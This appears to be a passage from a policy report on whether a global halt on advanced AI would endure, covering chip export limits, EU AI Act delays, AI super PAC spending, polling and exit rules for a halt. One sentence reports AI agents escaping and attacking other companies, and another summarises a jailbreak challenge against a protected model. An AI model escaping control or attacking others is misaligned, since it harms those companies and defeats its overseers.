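Trump's administration tightened limits on AI chip sales to China in 2025 and then loosened them. In April it required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which Nvidia said would cost it up to $5.5 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Trump in person, and in July the administration said it would grant the licences. It then arranged to take 15% of the revenue from these sales. Madhani and Rugaber (2026), in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, list this deal among Trump's many interventions in private companies.

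In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the raw processing speed of the H20, in return for a 25% share of the sales. In January 2026, the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider applications for chips of this class case by case instead of refusing them by default. It capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States and kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips banned. The ban on chips as powerful as the H200 had lasted a little over three years.

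Lobbying and bargaining explain the reversal on H20 sales better than new evidence does. Officials who wanted to allow sales argued on security grounds that Chinese developers who could buy American chips would stay dependent on them, whereas a strict ban would help Huawei and other Chinese companies build a rival industry. If they were right, the change was an honest revision of a policy that wasn't working. But the H20's military usefulness hardly changed between April and July 2025, and a payment to the US government doesn't make a chip any safer to sell. In those three months, Nvidia lobbied hard and Washington negotiated with Beijing over trade and rare earths.

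A halt could weaken in the same gradual way. A company that won an exception for one modest training run could ask for a larger one a few months later.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later. Suppliers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide who can borrow money, would have to manage the risks, keep records and make sure people could oversee the system. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts.

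In July 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission said there would be no pause, but proposed one that November. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's main duties would have started, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

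The Commission had a good technical reason for the delay. The bodies writing the detailed standards had fallen far behind, so companies would have had to comply before they knew exactly what compliance involved. But the standards were already behind schedule in July, when the Commission ruled out a pause, so lobbying probably explains why it changed its mind.

The postponement is also an example of Kydland and Prescott's time inconsistency. Companies that expected it had less reason to prepare for the original date, and as more companies were unprepared, postponing became more reasonable. The duties remain law, but after one delay, companies have more reason to expect another.

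Other parts of the Act became stricter over the same period. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in Europe and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The companies that wrote in July 2025 had wanted to delay these rules too, but the enforcement powers took effect on the date lawmakers had set in 2024.

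The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned nudification apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Like human cloning, these apps disgust many people, and few respectable companies would want to defend them.

### Lobbying, new governments and honest revision

| Limit | Start date | What happened | Main cause of any retreat |
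|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to report large training runs | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | New government |
| US cap on chip exports to most countries | Due in May 2025 | Dropped two days before it applied | New government, with the chip industry's support |
| US ban on selling H200-class chips to China | October 2022 | Licences possible since January 2026 | Lobbying and trade bargaining |
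| EU duties for high-risk AI | Due in August 2026 | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Lobbying and late standards |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | Took effect on time | None |
| EU ban on nudification apps | December 2026 | Took effect on time | None |

Good-faith reconsideration clearly played a part only in the European delay. The effects of lobbying and of a new government are harder to separate. Nvidia also objected to chip limits under Biden and mostly lost, but its lobbying succeeded after an election brought in a president more willing to listen. A halt might likewise withstand years of lobbying and then give way soon after a change of government.

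These cases fit Tsebelis's theory of veto players, which holds that policy is harder to change when more actors must agree. The president's administration could weaken each of the American limits without a vote in Congress, and it ended two of them. The Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to change the AI Act, and together they moved its deadlines but kept its requirements.

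Governments might defend a halt more firmly than they defended these limits. A president who believed that a chip could help bring about human extinction would presumably not approve its sale in exchange for a 25% cut. But governments would also face much more pressure, because a halt would stop AI companies from building more capable models, which all of these limits left them free to do.

### Washington's answer to the calls for a slowdown

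On 12 September 2026, Amodei and the heads of other leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Asked about it the next day, Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel. But he accepted that the government could put guardrails in place.

TechRadar quoted Vice President JD Vance's response in its headline, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The article points out that no company had named a model it would release later because of its promise to slow down. David Sacks had made much the same complaint when he dared the companies to slow down on their own.

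These responses don't suggest that the administration was close to accepting a halt. Trump treated AI as a race with one winner, and in the game-theory models that belief makes restraint hardest to sustain. If he also thinks the danger is imaginary, he has no reason to fear what would happen after winning.

Even so, about two weeks later Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because Trump now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also supported building more data centres on the same occasion.

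The accord commits companies to more scrutiny than they had before, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. But neither the accord nor the US-China hotline for AI incidents limits what AI companies may build. A halt would still benefit from a hotline, because American officials who suspected a secret Chinese training run could ask about it before they retaliated or withdrew from the halt.

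In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a government testing programme before release, and would fine those that don't at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A company can therefore support regulation and still lobby over how strict it should be, and AI companies would probably lobby over the exceptions to a halt in the same way.

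Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill that Trump opposed would still need a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

### Money in the 2026 elections

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, a heavy defeat for much of the AI industry, which had wanted the ban. The following month, wealthy supporters of the industry launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favors light regulation and a single national rulebook overriding state laws. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

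The super PAC network Leading the Future started with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

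Much of this money was spent for or against Alex Bores, a House candidate in New York City who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal filings and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on his race. Stan reports slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in support. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores in the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

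By the autumn, public anger over data centres had grown and the networks had become more cautious. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most that Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

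Most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, but Republicans did badly overall in this election, so the losses don't prove that AI money was useless or backfired. Some widely reported totals also reflect cryptocurrency more than AI. White (2026) counts nine losses for the two industries in the first twelve competitive races called in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, but cryptocurrency groups accounted for about $170 million of their combined $250 million.

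The results weaken the simplest version of Olson's argument, in which a rich and organised industry beats a scattered public. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. When voters notice an issue and dislike the industry, opponents can use the industry's spending against it. But Downs would expect voters to lose interest eventually, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

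A halt would also give the industry a reason to spend much more on politics. The biggest technology companies spent roughly $800 billion on data centres and their equipment in 2026, about ten thousand times as much as AI super PACs spent on congressional races. Supporters of a halt could not count on Public First's donors either. Anthropic's chief executive rejects a pause, so the two networks might well both oppose a halt.

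### What the November market fall shows

Share prices began to fall sharply two days after the election, before Congress had passed any limits on AI. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, dropped 4.4% as investors sold AI stocks. *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory* (Fitzgerald, 2026) attributes the losses among data-centre companies to investors expecting more regulation and more scrutiny from Congress.

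A scandal at Nvidia made the fall worse. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman whom American officials suspect of having worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she did. By 20 November the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its October peak. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) also mentions doubts about whether AI companies' high valuations and heavy spending were justified, and election victories by candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction. Nobody can say how much of the fall each caused.

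Trump started pressing for Huang's return almost as soon as Huang resigned. Tangermann's *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (2026) reports that Vance, the commerce secretary and the treasury secretary helped persuade Nvidia's board, and that Trump dialled into a board meeting. The board had ruled out bringing Huang back less than a week earlier. It reinstated him on 23 November, and that day the S&P 500 rose 4.7% and Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% (Associated Press, *US stocks surge after Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia’s CEO*, 2026).

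Madhani and Rugaber report that Trump feared for the stock market, by which he has long judged his own success, and that its movements have influenced his decisions on tariffs and the war with Iran. He also worried that a Chinese company might hire Huang, and he sympathised with a man who had lost his job over affairs. He had a financial interest as well. He held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, though the White House says outside institutions manage his portfolio without his involvement.

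The episode is good evidence that this government will go to unusual lengths to support AI share prices. Trump intervened while Nvidia's board was still investigating whether Huang had been the target of a foreign spy, although he assured the board that officials knew of no security threat. The episode is weaker evidence about AI regulation, because Trump didn't relax any limit on AI to lift the market. Politicians from both parties criticised his intervention, and Peck (2026), in *It's still Trump's stock market*, quotes investors and analysts who fear that political interference will make American companies less attractive in the long run.

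A halt would probably cause a much larger fall than the one in November, because it would remove the main reason for most of that $800 billion in spending. The losses would spread well beyond the AI companies. The richest tenth of American families own about 85% of stock wealth, but many other people have retirement savings in the market, and rising share prices have supported consumer spending. Whoever signed the agreement would have to accept these losses at the start, when the public was most frightened and most likely to tolerate them.

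After that, the fall in share prices would be over and would weigh less heavily against the halt, but the prospect of a rebound could still be a reason to end it. Any later president could expect the market to surge on the announcement that AI development would resume, perhaps by more than it did after Huang's return. Voters would see that gain within hours but might see no sign of the added danger for years.

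## What surveys show about public patience with limits on AI

A president tempted to end a halt to help the stock market would also have to consider what voters thought of the halt. Nobody has lived under a halt, so pollsters can't yet measure patience with one. They have asked people, mostly in the United States, about the speed of AI development, pauses and bans, and the answers depend heavily on which other options the question offers.

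Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the speed was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76% to 54%.

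Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another September poll, concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

### Support for a ban depends on the alternative

Pollsters usually find majority support when they ask only about a pause. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a 2025 survey about a pause until stronger regulations were in place. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that even among Republicans, 63% supported the bill.

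For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. This is close to an open-ended halt because it has no end date and no definition of proof. The institute made voters choose between the ban and one alternative at a time.

| Poll of Americans | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
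| YouGov, 2023 | Six-month pause | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Pause until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban until proven safe, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban until proven safe, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

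By wide margins, respondents preferred the ban to no regulation and mandatory standards to the ban. In a similar poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, Americans preferred regulating AI to banning further research by 62% to 18%, but were almost evenly split between a ban and no regulation, according to The Greek Courier (2026). That is a bad sign for the research ban in MIRI's draft.

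Yet 82% of voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. This may not mean they support a halt, because the standards in the survey were also meant to stop AI from evading human control. Voters may have thought they could get the same safety without a ban. Supporters of a halt believe they can't, and would have to persuade the public of this. Opponents would only have to propose a plausible set of standards, which they could do in any year of the halt.

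A sizeable minority of Americans would never want to lift a ban on superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires public buy-in before a ban can end. If that meant 70% support, and the 30% never changed their minds, every other American would have to agree to end the ban.

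### Has support grown since 2023?

Concern about the speed of AI has probably grown, but pollsters have asked about it in too many different ways to say by how much. In 2023, 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. In 2026, the figure was about half of voters in a September poll reported in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), 57% in a Blue Rose Research (2026) survey of 6,594 people, 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, and 71% in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The gap between the highest and lowest 2026 figures is larger than the apparent rise since 2023.

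There is even less sign that support for a ban has grown. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that in 2023, 63% of Americans supported banning smarter-than-human AI. In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped and attacked other companies, 58% of registered voters opposed letting companies build superintelligence, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The surveys asked different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that support fell either.

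Surveys that repeat the same question show mixed trends. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still more than in 2023 or 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. That trend may since have reversed in Britain, where YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings from the industry in September 2026.

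*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that people will find it harder to support restraint as they come to depend on AI, and recommends letting them keep using existing systems. Americans are using AI more. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% had used it to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. So far, they have not become noticeably happier with the speed of AI development as their dependence has grown, but no government has yet asked them to give up the next model.

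### When restraint has a price

The downside of limits that pollsters most often mention is falling behind China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The same firm got a similar result a year earlier, although most voters in that survey also wanted America to stay ahead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep America ahead of countries like China.

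These results show which side more voters take when faced with the trade-off, but not how many people change their minds because of it. They also concern rules that bind only America. Under a global halt, China would have stopped too, so the fear of falling behind would matter mainly if Americans suspected China of cheating.

Demand Progress, which campaigns for regulation, provides a rougher measure in *Instead of Listening to Americans*. In its poll, 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". Reluctance to slow AI may explain part of that 22-point gap, but so may a dislike of government.

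Only an experiment that varies the cost and nothing else in the question could separate the two. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes such an experiment on AI in the workplace, which ran in eleven countries in spring 2024. People most wanted strict rules when AI destroyed jobs without making firms more profitable. Demand for those rules fell sharply among voters on both the left and the right when AI also created jobs. Support for a halt might therefore fall if people came to believe that the forbidden systems would bring them work.

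There seems to be no published experiment on public support for a halt that delays a cancer drug, keeps prices high or slows income growth. After ten years of a halt, these effects would probably be among the main arguments for ending it.

### China and the rest of the world

The few surveys from China suggest much less support for a pause. China Brief's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports on 1,028 students at the country's two leading universities in April 2024. Of these, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems and 43% opposed it. In an earlier poll by a Beijing research centre, 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models.

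However, 85% of respondents in the Chinese student survey wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61% doubted that AI would be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Students at elite universities don't represent the whole country, and they may have been reluctant to contradict the government, since they had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid. But the wider public seems optimistic about AI too. An Edelman poll found that 87% of people in China trusted it, compared with 32% in the United States (*Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows*, 2025).

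Nobody seems to have published a representative Chinese survey about an open-ended halt. China's leaders don't have to win elections, so public impatience might threaten a halt less there, but public fear of AI would also do less to sustain it.

Europeans generally support regulation but are less pessimistic about AI than Americans. In a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% in continental Europe (Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*). In Germany, *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026) has a headline about a large majority for a pause, but the article describes support for slowing AI down.

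*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. They tended to prefer safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. This is somewhat encouraging for an international agreement, but none of the proposals was a halt. Finke notes that data on support for limiting AI are sparse in most countries. This matters because a global halt would need the cooperation of many governments whose voters have not been polled on the question.

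### Agreement and priority

People can support a halt in a survey without caring enough to vote for one. AI does now rank fairly high among their worries. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, reported by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. But people may worry about AI because of jobs, fake videos or electricity bills, and a halt on training new models would not necessarily help with any of these.

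In August 2026, likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided endorsing Sanders's proposed pause on AI, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). They had been just as wary of his call for a data-centre moratorium in late 2025, but by the following summer candidates from across the political spectrum wanted state-level pauses on building data centres.

Many Americans voted against noisy data centres near their homes in November 2026, but they weren't necessarily voting for a worldwide halt. There is no good evidence that fear of superintelligence decided many races.

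Neither US party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, also write that AI hasn't become a strongly polarising issue. The lack of a strong partisan divide would make it easier for a halt to begin with support from both parties. If one party later campaigned to end it, many of that party's voters might change their minds even if the danger hadn't changed.

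### What pandemic rules suggest about patience

The COVID-19 pandemic is probably the best-measured case of people losing patience with a restriction. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours and hypothesized pandemic fatigue* (Petherick et al., 2021) draws on almost 240,000 survey responses from 14 countries, collected between March and December 2020. The surveys used the same questions throughout, so the researchers could see which habits people gave up. People kept their distance from others somewhat less carefully over time, which was burdensome, but wore masks more, which was easy.

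If the same were true of a halt, people would tolerate it for longer when they hardly noticed it. Most people wouldn't have to do anything to comply, and under MIRI's draft they could keep using the AI they already had. They would miss out on better systems, but going without a product that doesn't exist is easier than not seeing friends.

The comparison is loose in other ways. The pandemic study covered ten months, whereas a halt might last for decades. During the pandemic, people could see from the death counts why the rules existed, and they could look forward to a vaccine. A successful halt would produce no such figures, and without exit criteria people wouldn't know what would end it.

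### Ten years into a halt

Today's polls suggest that an American government could win majority support for some kind of pause, especially after a frightening accident. They also show that this majority could shrink quickly if opponents offered strict safety standards instead. They can't show what people would think after living with the drawbacks of a halt for ten years, because hardly any questions mention a specific drawback and no respondent has experienced one.

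The electorate would also change. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, so after ten years roughly one adult in seven would have been a child when the halt began. They might not remember the events that led to it. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about AI than people over 60. The AI Policy Institute found the opposite, with 41% of voters under 35 more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. Because the polls disagree about young adults today, they are a poor guide to what young adults will think in 2036.

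Support for a halt could also decline too slowly for anyone to notice at first. If it started at 68% and fell by two points a year, each year's change would be smaller than the margin of error in most polls, but after ten years only 48% would still be in favour. Governments could detect this by asking a large sample the same questions every year, including whether people would still choose the halt over strict standards and what they thought they were giving up. The same survey could detect the opposite problem, that people had grown used to the halt and no longer wanted to hear that it was safe to end it.

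## Whether agreed exit rules would make a halt last longer

People might tolerate a halt for longer, and governments might be more willing to join one, if they knew what would end it. But a published test or date would also give opponents a specific target. Comparable treaties have no exit criteria, so Finke had to compare possible exit conditions mostly by reasoning about how governments and companies would respond to them.

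The analysis assumes that China and NATO's members have capped the compute used in any training run, as in MIRI's draft, and will raise the cap in steps. Some countries outside the agreement can also develop AI, though much less well. No member can switch off another's computers, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### Four standards for an exit condition

Finke judges exit conditions by four standards:

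- **Accuracy:** the condition tracks the real danger, even if companies try to game it and opponents of AI try to block it.
- **Verifiability:** members can agree on whether the world has met the condition, using evidence they all trust.
- **Sovereignty:** each state keeps a plausible way out in case its view of AI changes.
- **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used the condition successfully.

Exit rules that are easy to verify are usually poor measures of the danger from AI. For example, anyone can check whether a set end date has passed, but the date has no connection to the danger. A rule based on progress in alignment would measure the danger more closely, though experts may disagree about how much progress there has been.

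Finke ranks accuracy as the most important standard, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The more they fear it, the less they should care about the other three standards, just as fear of nuclear war led states to accept inspections. If their fear faded during a halt, governments might come to resent an exit condition they had accepted at the start.

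### Seven kinds of condition

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
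| Conditions agreed later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are Finke's judgements, not measurements. The paper's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, not medium. None of the conditions scores high on both accuracy and verifiability.

An agreement with no exit condition could still end if every member consented. Members would probably consent only after the danger had fallen, but they might also fail to agree until long after that.

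A record without incidents is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that stronger models would be safe, because people would still be using existing ones. Someone who wanted to prolong the ban could cause an incident on purpose. Criminals could also prolong it without meaning to, since one database attributed 211 of the 370 AI incidents it counted in 2025 to malicious actors.

MIRI's suggested conditions for ending a halt include a single global project, which would remove the pressure to race. But if the agreement required a particular country to join the project, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

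Preparedness covers both alignment research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, job losses and other effects of AI. It is the most accurate condition in the table, but somebody has to decide how much preparation is enough.

Governments could decide later on the conditions for loosening a halt. To protect the ozone layer, they agreed in 1985 to do research and did not set binding limits until 1987. AI develops too fast for such a delay, so Finke would impose the limits immediately and postpone only the conditions for loosening them.

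### Five years to agree on the conditions

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Five years may be too short. The International Whaling Commission's scientists took more than eight years to produce a formula for safe catches, which was a much easier problem.

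A member could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke imagines an outside country that has just obtained enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data centre. Developers have completed a large one in about four months, so a longer notice period could let the outsider get ahead before members were free to respond. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

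The short notice period would also make the agreement more vulnerable to changes of leader. An American president who gave notice on inauguration day, 20 January, could take the United States out of the agreement by 20 May. Under MIRI's draft, the same president would have to wait a year.

### How an expert council would work

Suppose the United States and China want to raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, but only if a council of experts approves. Finke suggests that the agreement's members appoint AI safety specialists, who would meet regularly.

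The voting rule would matter a great deal. A council might have twelve experts who judge independently, each with an 80% chance of approving a safe step and a 40% chance of approving a dangerous one. If the vote must be unanimous, the council would approve only 7% of safe steps and almost no dangerous ones. If eight votes are enough, it would approve 93% of safe steps and 6% of dangerous ones. Real experts would read the same evidence and might make the same mistakes, so the eight-vote rule would protect people less well than in this example. Under that rule, a government that appointed five members who always voted no could still block every step.

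The council would also need a test for whether the agreement should end. It could estimate the chance of a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years, both with the agreement and without it. The agreement would end once it no longer reduced that chance by much. (The paper states this condition the other way round, apparently by mistake.) But governments might reject the council's conclusion because they were more or less cautious than its members, or because they worried more about unemployment.

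Governments could instead give the council a list of technical problems for researchers to solve, like the prize problems in mathematics. One might be to build an AI system with a mathematical proof that it meets safety requirements. Another might be to explain a model's outputs from a complete set of understandable concepts inside it. Many developers treat the first as impossible in practice, and nobody has agreed on a precise version of the second. Finke doesn't recommend any particular test and doesn't think any would be enough alone.

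Even if the experts agreed on the size of the danger, they would still have to decide how much of it to accept. Carlsmith warns against demanding formal proof or near-total consensus, because waiting is dangerous too. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than some threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

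For example, suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of research removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The first year reduces the risk by 5 percentage points, the eighth by about 0.7 and the fifteenth by about 0.09. A council that cared only about the lives of people alive today would end the halt after seven years, while one that cared only about humanity's survival would wait for fourteen, even if both agreed on all the facts.

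To judge a model, the council would need to see how its developer built and tested it. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors. But if the council had Chinese members, American officials would probably assume that anything it saw would reach Beijing. Carlsmith points out that leaked methods would help secret projects, so the approval process could shorten the time a halt could safely last. More neutral reviewers or AI-assisted checks might reduce this problem, but nobody has shown that rival powers would trust them.

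Companies would meanwhile design their models to pass the council's tests. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council that had seen only the first result might have approved the model.

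Opponents of AI could also exploit the process by repeatedly asking for more tests or refusing to agree on what evidence counts, much as opponents of whaling never agreed on inspections.

### How exit rules could strengthen a halt

Exit rules would probably help most by making governments more willing to sign. Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt a halt that has no serious plan for approving further progress. Koremenos's work on flexible treaties supports this view. Finke argues that a state with too little freedom to leave becomes more likely to cheat.

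Public exit criteria could also make the halt easier to defend to voters. A government that had met four of ten conditions could show progress toward ending the ban. If it had still met only four a decade later, the list would embarrass it. There seems to be no survey comparing support for a halt with exit criteria to support for one without them.

Companies would have more reason to pay for safety research if it could win them permission to build better models. But they would have to trust the government to keep its promise. If permission was worth $10 billion to a company, but the company saw only a 30% chance that the government would grant it after the test was passed, the company would gain on average only if it spent less than $3 billion on passing. Kydland and Prescott describe the same risk for inventors, who rely on the government to honor patents.

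Exit rules might also stop governments from ending a halt too soon. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could lift the ban whenever both wanted to. With a published exit test, they would have to persuade people that researchers had passed it, or openly break their own rule.

### How exit rules could weaken a halt

A fixed end date would let all opponents of the halt focus their lobbying on the same moment. Finke also expects that developers who think the agreement won't be renewed would spend its final years preparing to resume. They could stockpile chips and plan training runs, so that AI development would jump ahead when the ban ended.

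An expiry date could weaken the halt long before it arrives. When states know when a repeated game will end, each can expect the other to stop cooperating at the end, which gives it less reason to cooperate before then. A review would do less damage if nobody knew how it would turn out, and an expiry date would do less damage if both states expected another agreement to follow.

Nobody can know in advance when a test will be passed, but researchers might pass it without making AI safe. *We're Not Ready*, an essay from 2023, warned that governments might lift a temporary ban because of safeguards that looked attractive but weren't good enough, or because they thought the ban's supporters had "cried wolf". Lifting the ban could then lead to the sudden jump in capability that Belrose feared.

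Exit rules could also be too strict. If governments demanded a proof of safety that nobody could produce, the ban would be endless but look temporary. The exit rule would then cause the outcome Barnett fears, in which restrictions last too long.

On balance, a good test for ending a halt seems more useful than a fixed end date because it gives companies a reason to work on safety instead of waiting. But nobody has written a test that is clearly good enough, while governments could already agree on a date.

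### Who has to win the argument

If governments can't agree on whether to continue a halt, the outcome depends on the agreement's default rule. Under MIRI's draft, the halt continues, so opponents need both the United States and China to support ending it. Under Finke's recommendation, the agreement ends after five years unless members accept new conditions or extend it. Supporters of the halt therefore have to persuade both governments, much as supporters of the American offshore drilling ban had to get it renewed every year.

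The difference can be large even if opinions are the same. Suppose each government independently has an 80% chance of wanting to keep the halt at any review.

| If the governments disagree | Halt survives one review | Halt survives three reviews |
|---|---|---|
| It continues | 96% | 88% |
| It ends | 64% | 26% |

Now suppose the danger has passed and each government has an 80% chance of wanting to lift the halt. The halt has a 36% chance of lasting past the next review if it continues by default, but only a 4% chance if it ends by default. Continuing by default prevents one impatient government from ending a necessary halt, but it also lets one government prolong an unnecessary one.

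Governments could try to get around this by keeping the cap where it was until the expert council approved a higher one, then letting it rise unless both governments objected. This would work only if they trusted the council with a great deal of power. Finke wants the members themselves to agree on the conditions, partly because an independent organisation might set them too strictly or too loosely.

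Either government could also withdraw, so a rule that continues the halt by default would protect it less in practice than in these calculations. But withdrawing is a public act that would strain diplomatic relations, whereas an agreement can expire without either government doing anything.

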